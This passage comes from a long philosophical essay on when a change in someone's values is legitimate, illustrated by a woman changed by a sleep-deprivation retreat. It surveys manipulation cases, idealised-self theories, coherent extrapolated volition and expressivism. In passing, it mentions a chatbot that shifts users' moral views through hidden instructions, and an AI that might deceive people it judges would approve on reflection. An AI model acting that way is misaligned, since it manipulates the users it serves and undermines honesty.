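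This revision also makes it easier for the retreat to pass. Suppose Nadia comes home, catches up on sleep, learns exactly what her hosts did and is furious with them, but still can't go back to seeing pigs as food. She would have resisted the process if she had understood it, so her new value probably fails the 1991 test. It passes the later one, because she isn't alienated from the value itself. Quante also finds the later test too weak. On his reading, it excludes a value only if the person is so deeply alienated from it that she can't present a settled sense of herself to others.

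The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes a further difficulty, which is that manipulation or oppression may have tainted the standards people use to assess their desires as much as the desires themselves. Christman's ban on distorted reflection deals with Nadia's judgment while she is exhausted. It helps less once she is rested and judges the retreat by the values it gave her, because those values are then the only thing that might distort her reflection.

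### Values implanted overnight

Mele invented several cases in which a person's values change overnight. In the best known, Sally was self-centred and somewhat cruel as a teenager, but worked on her character until she was one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon.

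Sally approves of her desire as fully as Chuck approves of his, yet Mele judges that she isn't morally responsible for the killing. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele’s Manipulated Agents* explains this judgment by her history. She was largely responsible for having become someone for whom killing George wasn't an option. According to the review, most participants in experiments with similar cases seem to agree with Mele.

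*Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) retells a pair of cases in which Mele reaches the same verdict about a change for the better. Pat feels guilty about being a mediocre father and spends years becoming a devoted one. Paul is a selfish father until scientists implant Pat's values in him overnight. The next day, each takes out a large loan to send his daughter to college. Pat seems to act freely, but Paul doesn't, even though he has considered and embraced his new values.

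The change need not involve a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values in the same way. If she isn't responsible for the killing that follows, the reason must be how her values changed, since nobody intended the change. By the same reasoning, a critic could object to a recommender system that changes people's values without anyone planning it.

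Small influences shouldn't excuse what a person does, however. Mele imagines Carl, who has promised himself to give up snacks for six months. Someone flashes subliminal messages at him that give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. He has similar urges anyway, so it would be odd to excuse him only for the snacks he eats because of the messages. Mele's condition therefore covers sudden, radical changes that the person didn't consent to and that made her want to do something her old values had ruled out for years. It doesn't settle Nadia's case, because her old values never ruled out caring about pigs.

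Paul may eventually make his new values his own, but it is hard to say how. He has time to consider them before he takes out the loan, but he judges them by other values that the scientists implanted. Mele's reply, adapted to Paul, begins with a value the scientists did not change. Paul has always cared most about his own happiness. Over the following year, he learns that nothing makes him happier than his children's welfare, so a value he has always held now supports the ones he was given.

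This test is promising, but the scientists can pass it easily. Paul's children make him happy largely because the scientists made him care about them. If the scientists had implanted a love of cruelty instead, cruelty might have made him happy, and the same earlier value would have supported that change too.

### Changing a desire from inside

Many people think it is worse to remove a person's desire than to stop her from satisfying it. Birks and Douglas (2017), in *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire*, look for a principle that would explain this. In their example, Andrew is about to drink a cup of tea, and Beata thinks caffeine is bad for him. She could pour the tea into a plant pot, or she could release a spray that removes his desire for it. Andrew goes without tea either way, but the spray seems worse in one respect. The same principle might explain why brainwashing troubles people more than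 being stopped by a locked door.

Changing a desire isn't always worse. If Beata correctly told Andrew that tea was bad for his health, and he then stopped wanting it, she would have done nothing wrong. Birks and Douglas consider whether the spray is worse because it bypasses Andrew's senses, but hypnosis works through the senses and seems just as bad. His inability to resist the spray doesn't explain the difference either, since people often can't resist a good reason. Their best proposal is that the spray doesn't engage Andrew in autonomous thought. Beata interferes with what he does in both cases, but by using the spray she also interferes with how he forms his desires.

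Up to this point, Birks and Douglas judge a change of desire by the process that produced it. They then ask why autonomous thought is valuable, and consider Joseph Raz's view that autonomy has value only when used for worthwhile ends. On this view, a man who plans and commits a murder acts no better, in any respect, than a man driven to kill by a poison. Birks and Douglas tentatively conclude that altering a desire from inside is especially wrong only if the desire isn't bad overall. Hypnotising a man out of wanting to murder his neighbour would then be no worse, in this respect, than locking him in.

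This conclusion again requires someone to rank the values. Whether Nadia's hosts did a special wrong by removing her taste for bacon now depends on whether that taste is bad. One could avoid this by claiming a right against mental interference that holds whatever a person thinks, but Birks and Douglas know of no plausible explanation for such a right. They grant that anyone who interferes may misjudge which desires are bad, or remove good ones too. This risk is a practical reason to follow a rule that treats good and bad desires alike, even if the difference between them matters morally.

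### Whether the method works in reverse

Another way to test a method is to use it to push similar people towards the opposite value. Suppose the sleepless retreat gets 30% of its guests to start caring about animals, and a retreat that uses the same method to promote the opposite value gets 30% of guests who did care to stop. If the guests were responding to reasons, the side with better reasons should have won more converts. So either the reasons are evenly balanced or the guests weren't responding to them. A critic can conclude this without knowing which side is right.

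To find out which explanation is correct, researchers could try the method on a question that both sides answer the same way. They couldn't ethically teach people to enjoy cruelty, but they could choose something minor, such as whether it matters to return a borrowed book. If a week of little sleep and constant company could persuade people that it doesn't matter as easily as it could persuade them that it does, neither side should put much trust in how the method changes people's views about animals.

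Skilled advocates make the results harder to interpret. Suppose half the jurors in a trial hear only the prosecutor and the other half hear only the defence lawyer. Each lawyer might persuade most of his half with real evidence. The jurors would all be responding to reasons, but to different selections of them. The Hong Kong chatbot, which moved moral ratings in both directions, may have worked the same way. If every juror heard both lawyers, the verdict would depend less on which lawyer had chosen the evidence they heard.

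A better experiment would vary the quality of the reasons as well as the direction. The table gives invented results for the retreat and a two-hour discussion.

| Method and direction | People who change with good reasons | People who change with poor reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat, towards caring about animals | 30% | 30% |
| Retreat, away from caring | 30% | 30% |
| Discussion, towards caring about animals | 30% | 10% |
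| Discussion, away from caring | 30% | 10% |

Each method works equally well in both directions, but only the discussion loses most of its effect when the reasons get worse. People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that an argument for it is poor, for example because it contradicts itself or relies on a false figure. But they can't always agree. Someone who thinks pigs don't matter, for instance, would see accurate footage of a sow in a narrow stall as a poor reason to give up pork.

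A method that works in only one direction may also be insensitive to reasons. Flattery probably makes people humble far less easily than it convinces them that they deserve more. That difference comes from people's vanity and isn't evidence that they deserve more.

### Children

The accounts considered so far mostly begin with someone who already has values and could resist or consent to a change. A small child can't do either, because her parents instil her first values through praise, example and habit long before she can judge them. Requiring that she direct the process would make every upbringing illegitimate, but limiting the requirement to people who already have values of their own would let parents instil whatever they like.

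Mele's story of Ernie is an extreme version of this problem. A goddess creates the zygote that grows into Ernie, knowing that he will perform a particular act thirty years later. De Marco and Cyr report that many people think Ernie isn't fully responsible for the act. But the goddess didn't bypass his capacity to control his values, because he had no such capacity when she made him.

The philosopher Gideon Yaffe thinks a boy is less free if someone confines him to a dark room from an early age, to make him too docile to rebel against a monarch, than if misfortune confines him in the same way. His reason is that the captor would bring the boy back on course if he began to stray, so fewer lives are open to him. This suggests a difference between parents who respond to every doubt with more pressure and parents who let a child drift. De Marco and Cyr object that a captor with enough foresight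 wouldn't need to keep watch. He could die as soon as his work was done, and his victim would be no freer.

The philosopher of education Michael Hand, in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), looks instead at how children come to hold their beliefs. He defines indoctrination as teaching that leads people to hold beliefs without regard to evidence or argument. Teachers can shape children's habits and feelings without indoctrinating them, and can try to persuade them that a moral standard is justified if the justification is sound. Hand thinks it is sound for rules that any group needs to live together, such as those against stealing and lying. Where reasonable people disagree, teachers should discuss the question without steering. His ban on indoctrination is a process standard, but teachers can follow his guidance about when to steer only if they know which moral standards are justified.

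The best reply to the objection about children is to apply the process standard once they have grown up. A child can't direct her upbringing, but it affects how well she can revise her values at twenty. *Beyond History* argues that accounts of autonomy have neglected whether a person is autonomous in keeping a value, rather than in acquiring it. By this measure, a farmer's daughter who learns to see pigs as food and a girl whose parents are vegetarian can both have a legitimate upbringing, provided both learn to question what they are told and meet people who disagree.

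Mikhail Valdman goes further and holds, according to *Autonomy and History*, that a desire's origins are irrelevant. On his view, a desire is autonomous if and only if the person has decided after deliberation that it is worth keeping and acting on. This is too lenient towards the retreat, since the hosts could defend anything they did by giving Nadia time afterwards to deliberate with her new values. *Autonomy and History* also argues that the view is too demanding, because people have many autonomous desires that they have never deliberated about.

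### Binding oneself and changing suddenly

Sometimes people give up the power to stop a change because they want it to succeed. A man who wants to care more about his family than about drinking might enter a clinic for six weeks and tell the staff to keep his car keys whatever he says. In the second week, he demands them back. If a change is legitimate only when the person can stop it at any moment, the staff make his change illegitimate by keeping the keys as he originally asked.

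A defender of process standards can reply that he directed the change by giving up that power. Views like Mele's make a similar exception for changes a person has arranged or agreed to. The reply is convincing when he knows what the clinic does and can return to his old life after six weeks. It is less convincing when someone binds herself for life to a group whose teaching will alter what she wants, because she can't know what she is agreeing to and will have no chance to reconsider.

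People also have no time to control a sudden change in their values. In George Orwell's essay "A Hanging" (1931), a condemned man in Burma steps aside to avoid a puddle on his way to the gallows, and the narrator sees for the first time how wrong it is to cut short a healthy life. The narrator couldn't have slowed or redirected this change, but few readers will think it defective for that reason. *The dual route to value change* proposes that values can change through automatic as well as effortful processes. If so, requiring deliberate control throughout would rule out much ordinary moral learning.

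It may matter how much of a person's outlook changes at once, not how fast it changes. De Marco contrasts Paul with Judith, in whom manipulators implant a single strong desire to punch her friend Jane. Judith still has all her other values, so she may well reject the desire if she reflects on it. Orwell's narrator is in a similar position, since he can compare his new view with everything else he believes about punishment and justice. A defender can therefore drop the demand for a slow change and require that people, unlike Sally, have a real chance to judge a new value by the values that did not change.

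### When the standard itself changes

A change of values can also affect what someone thinks of the process standard. Suppose Nadia joins a religious order and comes to believe that wanting to direct one's own life is vanity, and that a good person lets someone wiser direct it. If she then learns that her change failed Ammann's test, she will consider the test vanity too. Self-direction is a value, and some people rank it below obedience.

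Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy should be neutral between values. On a purely procedural account, someone who freely and thoughtfully chooses a servile life can be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who think this shows that autonomy also requires certain values or the ability to recognise certain norms. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) defends an account based on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. Critics who adopt such an account can object to the servile life, but they need to know which reasons are genuine. A process standard was attractive because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

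The best reply is that a process standard can settle a dispute if it is acceptable to both sides, even if it isn't neutral between all values. Vegetarians and farmers each have reason to want the other side to stop using sleepless retreats and chatbots with hidden instructions. Ammann similarly argues that anyone who wants to protect her own ability to change has reason to protect other people's. She adds that people who didn't know what position they would hold in society would choose rules that protected everyone. These arguments won't persuade a fanatic who would gladly give up his own protection to save others from error.

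One could also judge each change by the standard the person accepted before it. Nadia wanted to direct her own life when she joined the order, so by that standard she can object to any method that deprived her of that control. But another woman's parents might teach her that obedience is the highest virtue, and a friend might then lead her, over months of conversation, to want to run her own life. By her earlier standard, the friend has corrupted her. Anyone who thinks the friend did her good has to rank self-direction above obedience as a value.

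## Measuring a change against what an idealised self would want

Nadia would judge her religious order by one standard before joining it and by another afterwards. Some philosophers would instead ask what she would value if she knew more and thought more clearly. On this view, a value is mistaken if she would drop it under those conditions, so she can be wrong about her values even if there are no moral facts.

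The idea is simplest when the mistake is factual. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who hands him box A gives him what he asked for, but not what he would have asked for if he had known. Philosophers have tried to find similar mistakes in basic values, where no single fact would correct the person.

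### Four definitions

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), imagined putting desires through "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts supported by the evidence of her day and corrects her errors of logic. He called a desire rational if and only if it would survive this process or arise from it. Brandt excluded praise, reward and evaluative language from the process because he wanted to know how facts and logic alone would affect desires.

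Peter Railton (1986) defines a person's good as what a fully and vividly informed version of her, free from errors of reasoning, would want her actual self to want. The definition relies on the informed self's advice because her own wants may not suit someone who knows less. A woman who knows everything has no wish to work on a mathematical puzzle, but the puzzle may still be worth the time of someone who can't yet solve it. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would be hard for him to digest, so his informed counterpart would want him to want clear fluids.

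David Lewis and Michael Smith developed two further versions in a symposium published as *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). For Lewis, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving doesn't value his drug. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means thoroughly imagining what having it would be like. Lewis allowed that what counts as a value may depend on who "we" are.

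Smith was concerned with which acts are right, not with value in general. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that a person has a reason to do something if and only if her fully rational self would want her to do it. That self has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones and a coherent set of desires. He added that people have such reasons only if everyone's fully rational selves would agree on what to do in the same circumstances. Smith had acknowledged in the symposium that someone can accept such an analysis of moral judgments and still think that no moral judgment is true.

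### Street's constructivism and Caligula

Sharon Street holds that something is a reason for a person if and only if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) describe her example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Ann is mistaken, because what she values, together with the facts about calculators, gives her a reason to buy one. We can see this without deciding whether counting grass is worthwhile.

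On this view, the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imagined Caligula would have reason to torture people. He wants above all to make others suffer, understands their suffering perfectly, and values nothing else that conflicts with this aim. Street accepts this conclusion. The philosopher Walden quotes her claim that the content of a person's reasons depends on "contingently given, evaluative starting points". Kantian constructivists disagree because they think reasoning about what to do commits everyone to certain moral duties.

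On Street's view, other people can still have conclusive reasons to stop Caligula. Real torturers are also rarely so coherent. Many of them love someone or resent injustice to themselves, and an argument can start from those attitudes. But suppose a cult turned a kind man into a perfectly coherent Caligula. His love of cruelty would be a mistake from his old standpoint but not from his new one.

Caligula is also a problem for Smith's definition. If even one fully rational person would want to torture others, fully rational people don't all converge in their desires. Smith would have to show that Caligula's desires are incoherent in some hidden way.

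### What the definitions imply about Nadia

The table sets out when each definition would count Nadia's new concern for pigs as mistaken.

| Definition | Her concern is mistaken if |
|---|---|
| Brandt | it would fade as she repeatedly and vividly called the facts to mind |
| Railton | her fully informed self would not want her, as she is, to have it |
| Lewis | she and people like her would not want to have it, however fully they imagined the lives involved |
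| Smith | fully rational people would not all want someone in her position to act on it |
| Street | it would not withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values |

Under all these definitions, whether a change is an error depends only on the resulting value, however the person came to hold it. If the friend, the film, the retreat and the chatbot would each bring Nadia to the same concern, and her idealised self would share it, then none of them would lead her into error. To criticise the retreat, we also have to ask whether its methods would have worked on her idealised self. The friend's argument might have, but sleeplessness would not, because that self reasons as if well rested. The retreat would therefore count as an exploit even if it gave her a value that self would endorse.

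The routes differ in how close they come to the ideal conditions. Comparing the dog with the pig is the kind of scrutiny Street has in mind. The slaughterhouse film gives Nadia some of the acquaintance Lewis requires, but she would also have to imagine the herders' lives. The retreat is the furthest from meeting Brandt's definition, because he excludes praise and social pressure. Nadia's concern is irrational by that definition if it would fade once she called the facts to mind away from her hosts, or if it depends on something false the chatbot told her.

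The definitions can also conflict. Suppose Nadia is lonely, and her fully informed self feels nothing for pigs but sees that caring about them would bring her friends and a purpose. Railton's definition then implies that caring about pigs is good for her, while Brandt's may imply that it is irrational. Railton meant his definition to cover only a person's own good. His account of morality includes everyone's interests, so a slaveholder could not defend slavery by showing that his fully informed self would want him to stay rich.

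In the mirror case, Nadia's idealised self may differ from the idealised self of the Nadia who started out indifferent, and on Brandt's, Lewis's or Street's definition both retreats might have corrupted her. Street's test counts against the friend's argument in the mirror case, because a principle that protects only creatures with plans for their lives would exclude her dog too, and she is probably surer that her dog deserves protection than she is of the principle. Smith's definition gives both Nadias the same answer. If all fully rational people would want her to spare animals, the first retreat led her to the right view and the mirror retreat led her away from it. If they wouldn't all want the same thing, she has no reason of this kind either way.

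### Whether one self can know every life

Full information about a life includes what it is like to live it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asks how an idealised self could learn this about every life open to her. Reports aren't enough if Paul is right about transformative experiences. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but someone who remembers a hundred careers can't find out what it is like to be a nun who has known only the convent. Or she might forget each life before starting the next and recover her memories at the end. She would then remember judging the convent as a believer inside it and as an atheist outside it, and she would need some way to combine the two judgments. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel thinks the limits we remove when we idealise people help shape their capacity to value things.

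*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises a related difficulty about choices that would make someone a different person, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper contrasts such choices with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating one flavour doesn't change how the other tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Nadia's adviser would have to feel both a rescuer's pity for the pig and a herder's ease in killing it.

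Rosati also doubts that Nadia would have any reason to listen to this adviser. If the adviser has gained an empathy that Nadia lacks, her recommendations may mean as little to Nadia as a chocolate lover's advice does to someone who hates chocolate. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's motives include her ideals. If Nadia would like to be more empathetic, the adviser is helping her become someone she already wants to be. This reply does not apply to someone without that ideal.

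Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser is impossible, and that her objections don't apply to more modest definitions, such as one where the adviser knows only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. A comment on the post *Against utilitarianism*, which outlines Sobel's argument, suggests that if some informed selves would recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable. This is reasonable, but it means the test gives no answer in many of the cases where people most want one.

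These difficulties come from assuming that we could perfect someone's knowledge without changing her underlying motives, an assumption that Loeb (1995) finds behind the theories' appeal. The assumption holds for Fred and the diamond. But if Nadia can't learn what a herder's life is like without coming to care about different things, full information will change the values we wanted to test. Loeb concludes that full-information theories are untenable.

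### The order of exposure

Even if an idealised self could take in every experience, the result might depend on their order. Suppose we measure Nadia's concern for animals from 0 to 10. She starts at 5 and thinks eating meat is wrong whenever her concern is above 5. To be fully informed, she must visit a slaughterhouse and live with the herders. Each visit to the slaughterhouse moves her concern halfway to 10, and each stay with the herders moves it halfway to 0.

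| Order | After the first experience | After the second | Her view of eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughterhouse, then herders | 7.5 | 3.75 | Not wrong |
| Herders, then slaughterhouse | 2.5 | 6.25 | Wrong |

The two idealised Nadias have had the same experiences and know the same facts, yet they disagree. Repetition, which Brandt requires, doesn't resolve the disagreement. If Nadia keeps alternating, her concern approaches about 6.7 after each visit to the slaughterhouse and about 3.3 after each stay with the herders, so her view depends on when she stops. Averaging the two results in the table gives exactly 5, but someone would still have to justify taking an average.

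Real people may be less changeable than this. Nadia might reach the same view whatever order she followed, but only evidence about how people respond to such experiences could show that, and nobody can run the full procedure.

### Choosing the conditions

Someone also has to decide which conditions are ideal. In a 1988 criticism of Brandt, David Velleman argued that there is no single way to represent facts vividly. A table of figures, a photograph and a film might all represent the same slaughterhouse accurately but move Nadia to different degrees, so requiring her to picture the facts vividly doesn't settle which representation she should use.

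The philosopher David Enoch asks why anti-realists should idealise at all. In a 2005 passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, he compares a person's responses to a watch. We keep the battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Nadia's responses create value rather than track it, we need another reason to prefer her rested responses to her tired ones. Anti-realists can answer that most people, including Nadia, prefer to be guided by their rested judgment. This is a good answer, but it relies on something people value.

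Joe Carlsmith's essay "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) considers three ways to justify a choice of idealising conditions. One is to find conditions that are best regardless of anyone's attitudes. Full information is the most plausible candidate, because a person who has it has nothing more to learn from the world. But full information doesn't settle how she should resolve conflicts between the things she values. Requiring her to be calm or empathetic as well already favours some values over others.

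She could instead use the conditions she now prefers, but then nothing corrects her if she prefers to stay ignorant, and she may be undecided about the conditions too. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which criticises attempts to give AI systems a fixed set of values, similarly argues that preferences for how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and that people disagree about them too. The remaining option is to use the conditions her idealised self would prefer, but we can't identify that self without having chosen the conditions. Such a test is also too easy to pass, since a thoroughly brainwashed person might choose brainwashing as the ideal way to form values.

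Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist must decide whether her idealised self would have read it. If so, that self is an egoist who thinks the book opened her eyes, and if not, that self is missing something that might have changed her mind. The same question arises about whether Nadia's idealised self would have attended the retreat, since it may convert her before she is fully acquainted with it. Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best treated as advisers, and that a person must choose for herself which to trust.

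### Corruption that survives idealisation

Brandt recognised that some desires might be too firmly set in childhood for any exposure to facts to remove them. Such desires are rational by his definition. If a father taught his son contempt for slaves, whether the resulting desire was rational or mistaken would therefore depend on how early and thoroughly he taught it.

Self-knowledge can sometimes reveal an earlier corruption. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and sincerely says he wants to stop Steve hurting people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred weakened, he would be horrified at his decision. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred really wants. Similarly, Nadia's concern for animals fails the test if she would give it up on learning that she had adopted it to please her hosts.

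This works because Fred still has a value that opposes his hatred. If someone had removed that value as well, his idealised self would approve of the killing. So it matters whether we idealise the Nadia who left for the retreat or the one who came home, since the second Nadia's approval may result from the change. We could idealise both. If neither idealised self would keep the new concern, it is mistaken, and if both would, it passes the test. If only the later Nadia's idealised self would keep it, the test is inconclusive. Even agreement is limited evidence when the earlier Nadia's values came from a bad upbringing.

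### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed extending idealisation to everyone at once. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. An AI would act on these wishes only where they converged. He named three things that make a person's idealised wishes a worse guide:

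- Spread is how unpredictable they are, as when small accidents would lead her to want different things.
- Muddle is how far they contradict one another.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to her present self.

A strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%, so convergence isn't a majority vote. The procedure requires much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something they would regret. Where people's development depends on decisions they haven't yet made, the procedure leaves their options open.

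Several recent papers on AI reject or modify this goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to think of humanity as having a hidden common goal for AI to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that this goal still makes what humanity would want the only standard, so a system that concluded that idealised people approve of well-meant deception would deceive actual people. It proposes fixed requirements such as honesty and accuracy, partly on the grounds that almost any goal depends on them. A requirement of honesty would presumably rule out the chatbot's hidden instruction, regardless of what Nadia's idealised self would think about pigs.

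### Where the idealised selves agree

The test can still be useful when idealised selves disagree. In the worked example, the fully informed Nadias disagree about meat, but their concern for animals never falls below 3. Suppose anyone whose concern is above 2 thinks it wrong to torment a dog for fun. Then every fully informed Nadia thinks it wrong, whatever the order of her experiences. If a retreat taught Nadia otherwise, all her idealised selves would judge her mistaken.

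The test can also decide cases where a value rests on a false belief or conflicts with something the person would keep under any reasonable conditions. If Nadia would lose her concern for pigs after a few good nights' sleep, and neither the slaughterhouse nor the herders would then bring it back, it doesn't matter which we show her first. But if she is rested and knows the facts, and whether she ends up caring depends on which she sees first, the test doesn't show that she is mistaken.

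In that case, her hosts can't justify changing her by claiming that she would want it if she knew better, because some of her better-informed selves would not. The hosts in the mirror case can't make that claim either. Yudkowsky thinks people should be wary of the claim even when they feel sure of it, because they are bad at predicting what one another's idealised selves would want and too ready to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good. Between friends, he would go no further than what the other person would readily agree to after hearing the explanation.

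## Whether a new value can be mistaken: realist, expressivist and relativist answers

Even when rested and fully informed, Nadia might care about pigs or not, depending on what she saw first. Many people would still say that one of these attitudes is right and the other wrong. If they mean only that they prefer one of them, it is hard to see how the retreat could have led her into a mistake. Philosophers who deny moral realism have tried to show that people can mean more than this.

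### MacIntyre's charge against emotivism

Emotivism, an early form of expressivism, holds that moral judgments express the speaker's feelings and prompt other people to share them. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that emotivism destroys the distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations. If a moral argument only expresses feelings, the person making it is just trying to bring someone else's feelings into line with his own. *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), a set of reading notes on the book, contrasts this result with Kant's morality, in which it is wrong to treat people as means rather than ends. One of MacIntyre's examples is the bureaucratic manager, who treats the ends he works towards as neutral and cares only about efficiency.

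MacIntyre thought some people had used moral language this way. In *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, Mahon (2013) retells MacIntyre's account of the followers of G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who believed that people directly detect goodness as a simple property outside the natural world. One follower, the economist John Maynard Keynes, recalled that whoever seemed most certain won their discussions. Moore would gasp in disbelief, and the writer Lytton Strachey would fall grimly silent. MacIntyre concluded that they were expressing preferences while claiming to report facts. In his view, emotivism described their use of moral language correctly but was wrong about what moral language means.

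He also drew a conclusion that emotivists had not. "That is bad!" appeals to a standard that doesn't depend on the speaker, which gives it a prestige that "I disapprove of this; do so as well!" lacks. If emotivism is true, there is no such standard, and moral language is seriously misleading. Nadia's friend would then be exploiting her slightly whenever he used the word "wrong", however good his argument about the pig and the dog.

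### Stevenson's rational and persuasive methods

MacIntyre's main target was the American philosopher Charles Stevenson. In a 1937 article that Mahon quotes at length, Stevenson proposed that calling something morally good roughly means "I morally approve of this; do so as well". He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest, where "interest" includes approval.

In Stevenson's example, two men, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold, argue about whether a public dole for the unemployed would be good. They could agree about all its consequences and still disagree. Stevenson thought no rational method could then settle the dispute, because the men already agree on the facts. But the sympathetic man might describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man begins to share his feelings. Stevenson called this method persuasive rather than rational, and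 saw no reason to neglect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he also concluded in his 1944 book *Ethics and Language* that some ethical disputes may be open only to non-rational methods.

This gives emotivists a partial answer to MacIntyre. They can distinguish someone who corrects a false belief about what the dole costs from someone who appeals to the listener's sympathy. But when people agree on the facts and disagree about a basic value, every method that could change anyone's mind is persuasive in Stevenson's sense. Giving someone a truthful account of poverty and depriving them of sleep for a week then both count as persuasive, although most people would want to distinguish them.

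Stevenson notes that people who disagree need not be domineering, since each may be willing to listen to the other, and this might help a little to distinguish moral persuasion from exploitation. But he also thinks moral words change attitudes in a "more subtle, less fully conscious way" than commands do, which makes ordinary moral conversation sound like hidden influence. MacIntyre complained that Stevenson's examples depict an unpleasant world where everyone is always trying to get at everyone else.

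A better answer is that emotivists can distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion by making a moral judgment. Stevenson and A. J. Ayer, the best-known British emotivist, both thought that a theory of what moral words mean doesn't commit anyone to a particular moral view. An emotivist may therefore disapprove of keeping people awake to change their minds and approve of describing poverty accurately. MacIntyre could reply that this disapproval is just another feeling, which the hosts of the retreat may not share. To answer him, an expressivist has to explain how the hosts could be mistaken rather than just feel differently.

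### Blackburn's account of being mistaken

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn tries to provide such an explanation with his quasi-realism, which aims to show that expressivists are entitled to say the things realists say. For example, "it is true that cruelty is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as "cruelty is wrong". Someone who says that cruelty is wrong whatever we think of it disapproves of cruelty in all circumstances, including when people have come to like it.

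An expressivist can therefore reject the argument that nobody can exploit basic values because no standard for those values is independent of the judge's attitudes. She can say that torturing animals would be wrong even if a retreat taught Nadia to enjoy it, so its wrongness doesn't depend on Nadia's attitudes. In the terms used for adversarial examples, the classifier *h* is Nadia's judgment and the correct answer *g* is what the person assessing her judges to be right, so *h* and *g* can differ.

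Someone's doubt about her own present judgment is harder to explain, because *g* and *h* then seem to be the same. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn begins with traits he admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that people who lack them form bad opinions, and says it would be "unpardonably smug" to think himself exempt. On his account, for someone to think that one of her moral views may be mistaken is for her to think that she might give it up if she improved in these respects. She can check this only by relying on some of her attitudes while examining others.

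This resembles the idealised-self test, but Blackburn is describing the state of mind of someone who suspects she is wrong, not defining a mistaken value as one that a better-informed person would drop. What would make her wrong is a moral question, and expressivism is neutral on it.

### Egan's argument

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that Blackburn's account fails for the deepest mistakes. He calls a judgment stable if no change that the person would regard as an improvement would lead her to give it up. The argument runs as follows, with Nadia as the expressivist:

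1. For Nadia to think that a judgment of hers is mistaken is for her to think that some improvement in her outlook would lead her to give it up.
2. If the judgment is stable, no improvement would lead her to give it up.
3. So Nadia can't coherently think that a judgment of hers is both stable and mistaken.
4. She can think this of someone else. Gibbard's coherent Caligula might go on approving of torture through every change that he would call an improvement, but she need not accept his idea of improvement.
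5. So Nadia has a guarantee, before she looks at any evidence, against a kind of error that other people can make.

If the argument works, expressivists can't avoid the smugness that Blackburn condemned. The argument also applies to exploits, because a deep enough exploit might leave someone with a stable value. Her friends could then think that she was beyond correction, but she could not think so herself.

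### Could a stable judgment of one's own be wrong?

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two kinds of change. A stable judgment survives every change that the person would recognise as an improvement, but it might not survive every real improvement. If Nadia's idea of improvement is poor, she may be unable to recognise what would correct her. On this reading, the second step of the argument is false, and anyone's stable judgment can be mistaken.

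Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that this doesn't describe Nadia's state of mind when she thinks "I might be stably mistaken", which an expressivist has to do. When Nadia calls a change an improvement, she expresses approval of it. So from her own point of view, the changes that are improvements seem to be just the ones she considers improvements.

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, answers that the thought is coherent because what would happen differs from what could happen. He is confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he doesn't completely rule out that it would float. Similarly, Nadia can believe that her judgment would survive every improvement while allowing a small chance that it wouldn't. She contradicts herself only if she is certain that no possible improvement could change her mind and still says that she might be wrong. Ridge thinks anyone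 that certain is smug, whatever she thinks about expressivism. He is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake, but he doesn't completely rule out the view of several clever colleagues that nothing is good at all.

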